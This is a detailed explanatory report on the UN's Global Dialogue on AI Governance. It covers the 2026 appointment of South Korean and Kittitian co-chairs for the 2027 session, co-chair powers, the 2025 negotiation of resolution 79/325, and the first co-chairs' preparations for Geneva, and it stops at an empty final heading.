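# South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis as co-chairs of the 2027 UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

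## The appointment in brief and how UN co-chairs work

On 16 October 2026 Khalilur Rahman, president of the United Nations General Assembly, appointed Cha Ji-hoon and Mutryce Agatha Williams as co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Cha is South Korea's ambassador to the UN, and Williams is the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a two-island state in the Caribbean. The Dialogue is a UN forum in which governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how countries might cooperate in governing AI. It first met in Geneva in July 2026. The second meeting will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. Cha and Williams will lead the preparations, as The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026) reported. They must also consult governments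 on a set of agreed points about AI, which the first co-chairs did not have to do.

### The General Assembly and its president

Every UN member state has a seat in the General Assembly. Each of the 193 members has one vote, so Saint Kitts and Nevis counts for as much in a ballot as China or the United States. According to *The GA Handbook* (Ruder, Nakano and Aeschlimann, 2017), a practical guide from Switzerland's mission to the UN, the Assembly can take up almost any issue within the scope of the UN Charter, approves the UN's budget, and appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council. Its decisions have real effect within the UN, but a resolution on an outside matter such as AI is a recommendation, and a government that votes for one takes on no legal duty. The Assembly can therefore set up a forum on AI and tell UN officials to run it, but it cannot make any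 country regulate an AI company.

The Assembly elects a president for each annual session, and the one-year term cannot be renewed. The presidency rotates among five regional groups, and the Asia-Pacific group's turn came with the 81st session, which began in September 2026. A group usually agrees on one candidate, whom the Assembly then elects by acclamation. This time there were two candidates, and Rahman, then foreign minister of Bangladesh, beat Andreas Kakouris of Cyprus by 99 votes to 91 in a secret ballot on 2 June (United Nations, 2026).

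The president of the General Assembly directs its meetings, manages the list of speakers and rules on points of order, but has no vote. Ruder and colleagues write that the president has "very little formal power" and has to rely on moral authority and the ability to bring people together. Choosing who will run a negotiation is one of the president's more consequential tasks, and there are more negotiations to staff than there used to be. In resolution 79/327, *Revitalization of the work of the General Assembly* (2025), members recognised that the president's tasks had grown in recent years and urged more countries to pay into the trust fund that helps support the office.

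In his vision statement as a candidate, reproduced on the United Nations' *President of the 81st Session* page, Rahman promised to work with the Secretary-General to focus the Dialogue on "practical guardrails and capacity-building for developing countries". He will be in office for the May meeting, but someone else will be president during the 82nd session, when the UN review that is to receive the governments' agreed points is due.

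A permanent representative is a country's ambassador to the UN, who heads its mission in New York and speaks and votes on the government's instructions. General Assembly presidents choose co-chairs from among these ambassadors. The ambassadors keep their regular jobs while they chair, so Cha has to treat governments impartially in one meeting and may have to argue for South Korea's position in the next.

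### How a president chooses co-chairs

On 17 October 2025, Rahman's predecessor, Annalena Baerbock of Germany, wrote to all permanent representatives that she had started selecting the co-chairs and co-facilitators for the 80th session (Baerbock, 2025). Anyone interested had until 24 October to tell her chef de cabinet, the head of her office. On 31 October she appointed the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs of the first Dialogue.

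Members do not vote on the co-chairs. In a typical letter of appointment, which the UN General Assembly (2025) published that November, Baerbock wrote that she had "the honour to inform" the ambassadors of a choice she had already made. She had chosen Williams as one of two co-chairs of a working group on the Assembly's own methods. A president may well consult governments privately beforehand, and has good reason to if the negotiation is to succeed. But the president decides, and members formally influence the choice only through the criteria they set in advance.

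Those criteria are in resolution 77/335, the UN General Assembly's *Revitalization of the work of the General Assembly* (2023). The Assembly encouraged its presidents to continue pairing a developed with a developing country whenever they appoint two people. It also "strongly" encouraged them to aim for equal numbers of women and men. It asked for regional balance only among speakers and panellists, not co-chairs. Choosing co-chairs from different regions seems to be a custom, as the news agency IPS describes such consultations as normally led by ambassadors from different regions.

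The United Nations' *Co-facilitators and Co-chairs for the intergovernmental processes in the 80th session* lists 19 new pairs between September 2025 and March 2026, and in every pair the two ambassadors came from different regional groups. The rule about development has been applied more loosely. Antigua and Barbuda served with Namibia, though both are developing countries, and one task went to the ambassador of Mozambique alone. Baerbock had warned that equal numbers of women and men would be hard to reach because women headed only about a fifth of the missions in New York. Women took 13 of the 39 places. The first eleven pairs each had a woman and a man, but six of the last eight were two men, which suggests that there were no longer enough women willing to serve.

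UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 makes the customary pairing of rich and poor countries a requirement for the Dialogue. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), covers the Dialogue and a scientific panel on AI, and it requires each session of the Dialogue to have two co-chairs, "one from a developing country and one from a developed country". South Korea succeeds Estonia as the developed-country co-chair, and Saint Kitts and Nevis succeeds El Salvador as the developing-country co-chair. The arrangement helps in negotiations because each co-chair can speak frankly to governments that might suspect the other's motives. The two co-chairs must also agree before they can propose anything to the other governments.

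The UN has two loosely distinguished titles for this kind of work. Co-chairs tend to preside over a meeting or a standing group, while co-facilitators tend to lead talks on a particular text, such as a summit declaration. Cha and Williams are co-chairs, but their task includes a good deal of what co-facilitators do.

### What co-chairs can do

Much of a co-chair's influence comes from calling meetings, setting the timetable and deciding the order in which governments take up the issues. In October 2025, for example, the ambassadors of Jamaica and New Zealand, who were co-chairing a group on the tasks that governments have given the UN, sent members a schedule of meetings and a plan to work in two phases (IISD, 2025). Cha had begun gathering governments' views by November 2026, and about 100 people attended the first consultation, according to Edaily's *韓 주재 유엔 'AI 글로벌 대화' 준비 시동…첫 협의에 100여명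 참석* (2026).

Co-chairs also identify the Dialogue's main topics, a power the Assembly expressly gave them. The first pair went further and asked governments and others to volunteer to lead the thematic discussions. In a June 2026 letter, they counted 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organisations (United Nations, 2026).

When governments want an agreed text, the co-chairs or co-facilitators write the draft and every revision of it, which diplomats call "holding the pen". This is probably their greatest power, because delegates react to the wording in front of them, and a government whose idea is missing from the first draft has to use effort and goodwill to get it added.

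In December 2025, for example, Baerbock asked the ambassadors of Barbados and Malta to lead a review of two UN bodies, one for economic and social policy and one for sustainable development. They first circulated an "elements paper", an outline of points that a resolution might contain, and held two rounds of informal consultations with governments. From these they wrote a nine-page "zero draft", the first full version. They were to introduce it at a third consultation on 1 May 2026, with written comments due by 4 May, according to IISD's *Zero Draft Resolutions on ECOSOC HLPF Review Available* (2026).

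A revised draft followed on 12 May, with a covering letter in which the two ambassadors said they had made "every effort" to reflect members' views. According to IISD's *Draft Resolution on ECOSOC HLPF Reviews Revised to Align with UN80* (2026), governments then went through the text line by line on 18 and 19 May and proposed further changes. The final draft, which dealt with how existing UN bodies should operate, went to Baerbock with a letter of 15 July, almost seven months after the appointment. That letter appears among the president's correspondence on the page of the UN General Assembly's *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on the UN80 Briefing* (2026).

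The resolution that created the Dialogue went through the same process. Costa Rica and Spain led the drafting, as Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel* reported, and by July 2025 they had reached a fourth revision.

### What they cannot do

A co-chair has no vote beyond their country's and no authority over anyone else's. The post also comes with no money. In resolution 79/325, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the Dialogue "within existing resources", which in UN language means without a new budget. It encouraged states, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute voluntarily and publicly, and to help pay the travel costs of participants from developing countries. Co-chairs can ask for such help but cannot count on it. For daily work, they rely on UN staff and the diplomats in their own missions.

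Co-chairs also cannot impose a text. A government that dislikes a paragraph can propose an amendment, withhold its agreement or, once the draft reaches the Assembly, call for a vote. The co-chairs can only redraft, persuade or leave the disputed point out.

How much this matters depends on the kind of document the co-chairs are writing. A co-chairs' summary is a report in their own name on what people said at a meeting. Governments do not negotiate it, so it commits none of them, and the co-chairs can write it fairly freely. After the Geneva session, the first co-chairs wrote that they had "observed four areas of emerging convergence", according to the version on the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. That phrase records their own impression, and a government that saw no convergence would have had no draft to object to.

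A negotiated text states what governments accept. UN rules sometimes require one. For example, the yearly forum on sustainable development "shall result in a negotiated ministerial declaration", according to the president of the Economic and Social Council, the UN body under which the forum meets, quoted in IISD's *Co-Facilitators for HLPF Ministerial Declaration Announced* (2026). Governments can challenge every sentence of a negotiated text, and the result is usually blander than a summary, but diplomats can later remind a government that it agreed to the text.

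Agreement at the UN usually means consensus, which is weaker than unanimous approval. The General Assembly adopts a text by consensus when no member asks for a vote. Members that dislike parts of the text may let it pass and say so afterwards. Most Assembly resolutions since 1975 have been adopted this way, and the share was 72 per cent in the latest session covered by WFUNA's *General Assembly Simulation Handbook* (2025). The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. The UN press account of that adoption also reports a recorded vote on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, with 114 in favour, only the United States against, and 19 abstentions.

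The second text passed, as the first had. A vote is quicker than consensus and prevents one unhappy government from holding up the others. But it also puts opposition on record, and because such resolutions are not binding, their value depends largely on who supports them. An agreement on AI would have little practical effect if the countries with the biggest AI companies had voted against it. Negotiators therefore have a strong reason to seek every government's support, and any large power willing to hold out can win concessions in return. In resolution 79/325, the Assembly told the second pair of co-chairs to hold consultations "to agree on" points about AI, but did not specify whether governments should do so by consensus or by a vote.

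## 2023 to September 2025: how the Dialogue was created and what it was told to do

Governments spent most of 2025 negotiating the Dialogue, an idea that went back to 2023. One of the last things they changed before setting it up was the instruction "to agree on" points about AI.

### From an advisory body to the Global Digital Compact

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up a group of experts called the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. Its recommendations included an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, according to IISD (2025). This division resembles the one in climate policy, where the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses the research and governments negotiate elsewhere about what to do.

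Both ideas went into the Global Digital Compact, an agreement among UN members on digital cooperation. Its first draft provided for a scientific panel and an "annual global dialogue", according to *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*, a bulletin from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. UN members adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. They kept the panel and the dialogue but dropped the word "annual".

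In the two promises, which Digital Watch reproduced, governments undertook to establish a panel "with balanced geographic representation" to assess the impact, risks and opportunities of AI, and to start a dialogue with "Governments and all relevant stakeholders" alongside existing UN meetings. They did not settle how many experts the panel would have, who would choose them, how often the Dialogue would meet, or whether it would have to produce anything.

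### Eight months of drafting

In November 2024 Philémon Yang, then president of the General Assembly, gave those questions to two ambassadors, Héctor Gómez of Spain and Maritza Chan of Costa Rica (Spain's Foreign Ministry, *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel*, 2025). In their first letter, they invited governments to give their initial views on 17 January 2025 (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2024). The timeline on the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* page lists twelve meetings with governments between then and June, and two with stakeholders, the UN's word for participants other than governments.

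The largest bloc in the talks was the Group of 77 and China (G77), a coalition of developing countries. Iraq spoke for it and Kenya negotiated on its behalf. In January, Iraq's delegation used the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) to ask for a Dialogue with a "strong intergovernmental foundation", so that states' priorities would be central to its outcomes. A month later, the G77 added that it wanted a panel modelled on the IPCC, with government representatives as the top tier, and a Dialogue that would lead to policy recommendations and "shared governance frameworks".

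Many civil society groups wanted nearly the opposite. Seven organisations and three academics and researchers signed ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025). They objected to the "government-centric approach" of the first full draft and asked for a panel free of political influence. They also opposed using the Dialogue to "further regulate AI through intergovernmental negotiated outcomes", which they thought would duplicate work elsewhere in the UN. Technology companies also lobbied through their trade association, CCIA (2025), which offered principles intended to "maximize" the "flexibility and value-add" of the two new bodies.

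#### The Scientific Panel

Chan and Gómez changed the design of the Panel more than once. In their zero draft of 19 March, they proposed a committee of 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General and a committee of 40 advisers elected by the General Assembly. The experts would control the Panel's reports and the advisers would contribute to them, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). ARTICLE 19 and the other signatories feared that the elected committee would "mediate or neutralise" what the experts wrote.

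By 15 May the two committees had become a single panel of 40. An appointment committee of 20, half from governments and half from the Secretary-General, would choose the panel's members. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes a new "Plenary on AI", a standing body of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work. The Plenary was fairly close to the top tier made up of governments that the G77 had wanted. But the G77 had told the ambassadors in March that it "strongly rejects" any selection committee.

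The second revision, on 4 June, dropped both the appointment committee and the plenary. Chan and Gómez wrote in their covering letter (UN, 2025) that it contained "bridging proposals" for the points on which governments disagreed. The Secretary-General would now propose 40 names and the General Assembly would appoint them. This replaced a selection method that some civil society groups liked. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, called the new draft a "clear regression" in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) and reported that the G77 could not support it either.

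Governments then argued about nominations. The June drafts required the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to member states' nominees. Chan and Gómez removed that phrase in July, but it was back in the final text. The G77 probably helped restore it, since it listed "meaningful participation in nomination processes" among its priorities when the resolution passed. According to the UN account of the meeting, the European Union's speaker told the Assembly the same day that the EU had consistently defended the Panel's scientific independence. Each side got part of what it wanted, since governments can nominate experts and the Assembly appoints them, but no government has a seat on the Panel.

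#### The role of stakeholders

The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities*, an outline by Chan and Gómez dated 28 February 2025, suggested "connected" tracks for governments and for everyone else. The G77 rejected the word "connected". It wanted governments to lead the policy discussions, and academics, companies and civil society to give technical and ethical advice.

The final design has a single meeting, which the G77 had not asked for. The May draft explicitly called the thematic discussions "multistakeholder". From June onwards the text used that label only for the plenary, the session for all participants, and Global Partners Digital complained that stakeholders now had just one segment. The change mattered less than Global Partners Digital feared, because the first co-chairs later invited stakeholders to help lead the thematic discussions. The G77's division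 of roles survived in one place, the consultations on common understandings, where only governments take part and stakeholders contribute views.

The location was also disputed. Chan and Gómez had first planned to open the Dialogue in New York in September 2025. ARTICLE 19 and its co-signatories called this "deeply concerning" because of the risks that activists from developing countries faced in travelling there, and they asked for Geneva. The G77 worried that developing countries would find it hard to follow a meeting that moved every year. The eventual compromise was a short launch event in New York and a first full session in Geneva, with later sessions alternating between the two cities.

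#### The exclusion of military AI

The limit to civilian AI first appeared on 4 June, in a passing description of the Global Digital Compact in the second revision of the draft UN General Assembly resolution. Three weeks later, Chan and Gómez applied the limit to the resolution itself. In July they extended it to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the preamble of the final text keeps that wording.

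It is unclear which government asked for this limit. The G77's published statements do not include the demand, although the group wanted both bodies to keep their "focus in the area of sustainable development", which is consistent with it. Global Partners Digital opposed the limit because the Panel and the Dialogue might now ignore "dual-use" systems, which have both civilian and military applications, even where they affect human rights. Facial recognition would be an example. The preamble has no test for when such a system counts as military, so in practice the Panel and the co-chairs have to decide.

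#### From a declaration to "common understandings"

The hardest question was whether, and in what form, governments should have to agree on anything about AI governance, and the answer was different in every draft.

| Draft (2025) | What governments would agree on |
|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Nothing; the co-chairs would write a summary |
| First revision, 15 May | A declaration for the General Assembly to adopt, in years when the Dialogue met in New York |
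| Second revision, 4 June | A chapter on AI in the review of the Global Digital Compact |
| Third revision, 24 June | A separate resolution on AI governance, before that review |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | A negotiated declaration, as an input to the review |
| Final text, 26 August | "Common understandings", as an input to the review |

The idea of a separate resolution "proved to be a contentious point", according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), so Chan and Gómez replaced it with a declaration in the fourth revision before the UN General Assembly. The diplomats leading the Compact's review would have run the negotiations on the declaration, and companies and other stakeholders could have endorsed it.

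Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) sent out that version on 17 July under a "silence procedure", meaning the text would count as agreed if nobody objected by 1 p.m. the next day. Someone evidently objected, because a fifth revision dated 1 August is among the documents attached to the UN General Assembly's *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Draft resolution* (2025), and the paragraph on the declaration changed before adoption. "Negotiations" became "consultations" and the "declaration" became "common understandings". The job passed from the leaders of the Compact's review to the co-chairs of the second Dialogue.

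The public record does not show who objected. The G77 probably did not object on this point, since it wanted "a clear outcome for the dialogue" and the new wording made the outcome less clear. More likely, governments wary of a new UN text on AI pressed for something weaker, and the G77 accepted it to get the two bodies established.

### Adoption and launch

When the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025, the G77 said it had shown "considerable flexibility" but warned other governments not to assume it was willing to give up its main priority, helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Denmark's representative, speaking for the European Union, said the consensus showed that the UN was still relevant to a fast-moving technology.

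Annalena Baerbock, who had since become president of the Assembly, chaired the launch meeting in New York on 25 September. It was an informal event where leaders gave speeches and does not count as a session of the Dialogue. In *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, Baerbock (2025) said the aim was to give every country, "large and small", a voice in shaping AI. She said that a handful of companies controlled nearly half of global research and that only a few nations hosted the data centres. She also warned that rules were lagging behind the technology and that AI's demand for energy could worsen climate change.

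Guterres described the Dialogue as a space where governments, industry and civil society could "advance common solutions together", according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* (2025). Latvia's foreign minister, Braže (2025), welcomed the launch on behalf of the European Union. Guterres had already opened a call for Panel candidates, which ran until 31 October.

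### What the Scientific Panel has to do

The first three paragraphs of the resolution deal with the Panel. Its 40 members serve three-year terms "in their personal capacity", so they do not represent their governments or employers. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their independence, and must keep doing so if appointed. In the June draft, the Assembly only "encouraged" such disclosure.

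The Panel's main product is an annual report, which the UN General Assembly requires to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". So the experts can describe what the evidence shows about a risk or compare the effects of different policies, but they cannot tell governments which policy to choose. They may also issue shorter briefs on particular themes, set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. The Panel elects two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who are separate from the ambassadors leading the Dialogue.

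The Panel's experts work from "existing research". Earlier in the talks, the February outline by ambassadors Chan and Gómez had included early warnings about new technologies and "targeted research" on gaps in countries' capacity, and the G77 had wanted the Panel to be able to commission studies. The final mandate includes neither the targeted research nor the commissioned studies. A panel of part-time experts without a dedicated budget would probably have struggled to do much original research.

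The Panel has to present its annual report at the Dialogue. It also updates the General Assembly up to twice a year, when governments can respond. In May, Chan and Gómez wanted the Dialogue's co-chairs to pass participants' suggestions back to the experts, but governments left that duty out. The Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in a recorded vote requested by the United States, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

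### What the Dialogue has to do

In paragraph 4 the Assembly established the Dialogue as a place to discuss international cooperation and share "best practices and lessons learned". It tied the discussions to two development aims: using AI to help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, and narrowing digital divides. It then listed seven topics:

- (a) safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
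- (b) gaps in capacity, including developing countries' access to AI applications, powerful computers and the skills to use them;
- (c) what AI means for society, the economy, ethics, culture and language, along with technical questions;
- (d) the "interoperability and compatibility" of governance approaches, or how well different countries' rules work together;
- (e) human rights;
- (f) transparency, accountability and human oversight, in line with international law;
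- (g) open-source software, open data and open AI models, which outsiders can use and adapt.

The word "including" comes before the list, so the co-chairs can add other subjects. Developing countries gained from changes made during drafting. In early June, item (b) was just "capacity gaps", and item (g) did not exist. By the end of the month, (b) was the longest item and (g) had been added. Human rights groups got items (e) and (f), but not the formal link to the UN's human rights office that they had also sought.

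#### Format, place and date

The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Each session has a plenary open to stakeholders, a segment for ministers and other senior officials, the presentation of the Panel's report, and thematic discussions. Two days is little time for 193 governments and hundreds of other participants, so most of the work on any agreed text has to happen between sessions.

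The Assembly attached each of the first two sessions to a larger event. The 2026 session took place in Geneva alongside the AI for Good Global Summit, which is organised by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. The 2027 session is to take place alongside a yearly UN forum in New York on science, technology and innovation for the Sustainable Development Goals. The resolution gives only the year and host event for each session, and the exact dates came later. Sharing an event saves money and travel, but makes it harder for the co-chairs to move the meeting if governments need more time.

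#### The co-chairs' summary and the money

The May draft would have required the co-chairs to write their summary "in consultation with member states and relevant stakeholders", CADE reported. Governments later removed that condition, which is largely why the co-chairs can write so freely.

The Dialogue has no new budget, so it relies on staff from across the UN system. In practice, ITU and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, have led a joint secretariat, according to the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026). The rule that donations must be public matches the G77's request for transparent funding. During the preparations for Geneva, the G77 reminded the first co-chairs that the resolution encourages travel support and asked for help so that delegates from developing countries could attend.

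#### The common understandings

Under paragraph 8, only the second pair of co-chairs must hold "intergovernmental consultations" "to agree on common understandings on priority areas for international artificial ...". They must take into account the summaries of "the previous Dialogues" and contributions from stakeholders.

The agreement must therefore be among governments. Cha and Williams organise the talks, but publishing their own view of where opinion is converging, as the first co-chairs did after Geneva, would not meet the requirement. Companies and campaign groups can submit proposals but have no say over the result. The Assembly did not specify how the text might then become official.

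The Assembly set no date for the common understandings, but it said they would serve as "an input" to the Compact's review and to later discussions. The review belongs to the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, so they have to be ready by the time governments take it up, but not by the meeting on 3 and 4 May. The reference to "previous Dialogues" in the plural suggests that the consultations could continue after that meeting, since only one full session comes before May 2027. An earlier draft before the Assembly named the summaries of both the 2026 and 2027 sessions.

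The common understandings are only an "input" to the review, so governments there can copy them into their own text, rewrite them or leave them out. The phrase "priority areas" is also vague. Governments could meet the requirement with a short list of subjects on which they want to cooperate, or they could add what they think should be done about each.

### How many sessions the Assembly mandated

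Some observers describe the 2027 session as the last one guaranteed because the Assembly named a place and a host event only for 2026 and 2027. In paragraph 12, it added that the "continuation" of the terms of reference for the Panel and the Dialogue "may be considered and decided upon" during the Compact's review. On this reading, both bodies lapse unless governments renew them.

But the resolution has no expiry date. In paragraph 5 the Assembly decided to convene the Dialogue "annually", and in paragraph 6 it said where the Dialogue would "initially" meet, which makes sense only if members expected later sessions. The word "may" also leaves governments free to take no decision at the review, and the instruction to meet every year would then still stand. The Panel's schedule also fits this reading better, since its members serve three-year terms that run beyond the 2027 review and must present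 a report at the Dialogue each year. After Geneva, the UN was still describing the Dialogue as taking place "each year".

The drafting history also supports the view that the mandate is for a yearly Dialogue with no fixed end. The June text would have required a review of both bodies. The G77 had said in March that neither needed one, and it later made the "continuity of the mechanisms" a priority. The final text softened the requirement to "may". Governments have so far scheduled two sessions, and a third would be held in Geneva in 2028. The third already has a legal basis, but it has no date, host event or assured funding, and the Assembly could still cancel it or change its form at the review.

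## October 2025 to June 2026: how the first co-chairs prepared the Geneva session

Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia had just over eight months to prepare, from their appointment on 31 October 2025 to the opening of the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Their preparations are the only precedent Cha and Williams have for running the meeting, and they have none for the common understandings.

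### Advice from New York University

In January 2026, New York University's Center on International Cooperation published an ambitious plan for the Dialogue. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposed that governments use the first two sessions to write a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" with three parts, on managing AI's risks, sharing its benefits and making national rules compatible. Six annexes would give the details. For example, one would set out a common way of testing the most advanced models, and another would cover access to computing power and data.

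The plan ran for 24 months. Governments would settle the Roadmap's outline in Geneva and negotiate the text afterwards, starting from a zero draft. Camelli and de Mooij also warned against spending two days on "scripted national statements". They suggested building each session around a few questions, with short speeches and a moderator. They thought officials could be candid because nobody would be negotiating in Geneva.

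López and Tammsaar agreed about the format. At a meeting in New York on 5 February, they stressed that they wanted to avoid plenaries made up only of speeches, according to the UN Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). But they did not take up the Roadmap. This was safer, because a dispute over six annexes could easily have used up the preparation time. It also means Cha and Williams have no outline that governments have already accepted.

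### Consultations from January to April

López and Tammsaar held their first informal consultation with governments on 13 January. The G77 again demanded an "intergovernmental focus", this time for the Dialogue's format, location and participation. By early February, more than 40 countries, about a fifth of the UN's members, had taken part in the consultations.

That figure comes from the UN Foundation's account of the 5 February meeting, which Cha hosted with diplomats from Kenya and the United Kingdom eight months before he became co-chair. Participants agreed that the Dialogue's agenda had to be selective. Governments also said they did not want to choose between innovation and safety, or between development and human rights, which made the agenda harder to narrow.

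López and Tammsaar heard from other groups on 18 March. They asked, among other things, what the groups saw as the Dialogue's "primary purpose and added value", according to the written version of a statement by MAP-AI, a project that had run events alongside India's AI summit. The South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) mentions a letter of the same date in which the co-chairs invited written proposals. The submission portal was open until 30 April, according to IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

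Some consultations took place outside New York. ITU and Switzerland organised one in Geneva, where the EU's delegation called links between New York and Geneva "key for the success" of the Dialogue, according to the EU's *Consultation on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Another, in Paris, was invitation-only. Participants there wanted to move from general principles to practice, according to the research centre IRCAI.

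### Seven topics in four clusters

On 1 April López and Tammsaar circulated the UN's *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*. They sorted the resolution's seven topics into four thematic clusters, each with its own discussion in Geneva. They had changed two of the clusters' subtitles by 20 May, when they sent a letter inviting stakeholders to register (UN, 2026).

| Cluster | Topics in the resolution | Draft subtitle | Final subtitle |
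|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI opportunities and implications | (c) effects on society, the economy, ethics, culture and language, and technical questions | Societal, cultural and economic dimensions | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical dimensions |
| 2. Bridging AI divides | (b) gaps in capacity; (g) open-source software, open data and open models | Capacity-building, access and digital foundations | Unchanged |
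| 3. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | (a) safe, secure and trustworthy systems; (d) compatibility of governance approaches | Responsible and interoperable approaches | Interoperability and compatibility of approaches |
| 4. Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights | (e) human rights; (f) transparency, accountability and human oversight | Transparency, accountability and human oversight | Unchanged |

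Both changes brought the subtitles closer to the wording of the resolution, which governments had already accepted. The EU had proposed a new title for the fourth cluster that included "human-centric", but the proposal was not adopted.

The four clusters covered all seven areas, so the co-chairs did not have to say which mattered most. The clusters "do not reopen or renegotiate" the areas, according to the UN's *FAQ*. Four discussions were also easier for small delegations to follow than seven would have been.

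But the grouping hid some disagreements. Open models went into the cluster on AI divides, where they appear mainly as a cheap way for poorer countries to use and adapt AI. None of the four titles mentions open models. They also raise a safety problem, because developers cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. The third cluster combines safety with the compatibility of countries' rules, but two countries can have compatible rules that are both too weak to make AI safe. Camelli and de Mooij had kept risks and rules separate.

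Human rights got a separate cluster because stakeholders had asked for one, although the co-chairs also expected rights to come up in every discussion. Tammsaar explained this at a press briefing covered in Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. A separate cluster guarantees time for the subject, but it also makes it easier for participants in the other three clusters to leave rights to someone else. After the session, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* was still asking governments to include human rights in their work on capacity-building.

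When governments discussed the draft on 8 April, the G77 supported the clusters but said the environmental effects of AI did not fit into any of them. It wanted the Dialogue to cover the energy and water that data centres use, and the mining of minerals for AI hardware, much of which takes place in developing countries. It also asked for more on jobs, on "unilateral coercive measures" (its usual term for sanctions), and on paying for capacity-building through a proposed Global Fund on AI. López and Tammsaar could add topics to the resolution's list, but they kept to four clusters.

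### How the programme changed

The G77 and the EU asked for different changes to the timetable. The G77 wanted a single, longer block of government speeches and more time with the Scientific Panel. It suggested dropping a recap planned for the second morning to leave more time for the thematic discussions. The EU (2026) complained that the draft already had more than a day of plenaries and asked for a better balance with multistakeholder sessions. It also objected to two sessions on the first day having the same title, about "interoperable" governance, because this put one cluster's theme above the others.

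The final programme, published by the United Nations, gave the G77 more of what it wanted.

| Type of session | Draft, 1 April | Final programme |
|---|---|---|
| Government speeches | 2.5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Plenaries for governments and stakeholders together | 4 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Scientific Panel's report | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Discussion of other AI governance initiatives | 1.5 hours, including the recap | 1.5 hours |
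| Thematic discussions, two at a time | 4 hours | 5 hours |

López and Tammsaar dropped the recap and extended the second day's thematic discussions from two hours to three. They added an hour for government speeches, which they still split between the two days. The Panel got no extra time, but its presentation was moved ahead of the speeches so that ministers could hear the evidence before they spoke. The plenaries still shared a title containing "interoperable", which now began with "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all".

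The two sides agreed on more time for thematic discussions, and the co-chairs provided it. But in both the draft and final programmes, they scheduled the discussions on safety and human rights at the same time, so a delegation with only one AI specialist had to choose between them. The G77 had asked the co-chairs to avoid overlapping meetings for this reason.

The G77 had also asked whether there would be a place for partnerships and pledges. In May the UN opened an online "Partnerships Hub", where governments and organisations could register voluntary projects. By the Geneva session it had more than 350 entries. The Hub let participants show concrete results without negotiating them.

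### The civil society letter of April 2026

On 16 April, 32 organisations, among them Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and Global Partners Digital, wrote to López and Tammsaar about procedure. They called the draft note "a good baseline", but most of the letter, Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is a list of requests:

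- at least half of the time in sessions for participants other than governments, with a chance to reply to each other on the spot;
- a civil society liaison to help the co-chairs before, during and after the meeting, and possibly with drafting the summary;
- background papers and guiding questions at least seven working days before each consultation;
- public reports on the contributions received, explaining how the co-chairs had dealt with them and where people disagreed;
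- money for travel and internet access, and protection from reprisals for people who took part.

They also wanted organisers to consider visa and immigration rules when choosing host countries, which matters more for the New York session than it did for Geneva.

Other groups made similar requests. Global Partners Digital's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance Joint Submission* (2026), from six organisations, called for direct exchanges instead of "one-way speech delivery formats". The trade association CCIA (2026) wanted companies and other stakeholders to participate "on equal footing with governments".

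The co-chairs met some of the requests. The UN published the written submissions online and paid for or otherwise supported the participation of some people from developing countries, with help from the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry. The G77 had also been pressing for travel support, so the letter was probably not the only reason for it. The UN's account of how it organised the session mentions no civil society liaison. Stakeholders did not get half the time, and the plenaries they shared with governments became shorter after the letter.

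Little in the final programme looks like a direct response to the 32 organisations. Their biggest gain was a co-chair's seat in each thematic discussion, but López and Tammsaar had already offered it in the draft of 1 April, two weeks before the letter. The organisations had no vote and no text they could delay, whereas the G77 speaks for most of the UN's members.

### What 1,532 submissions showed

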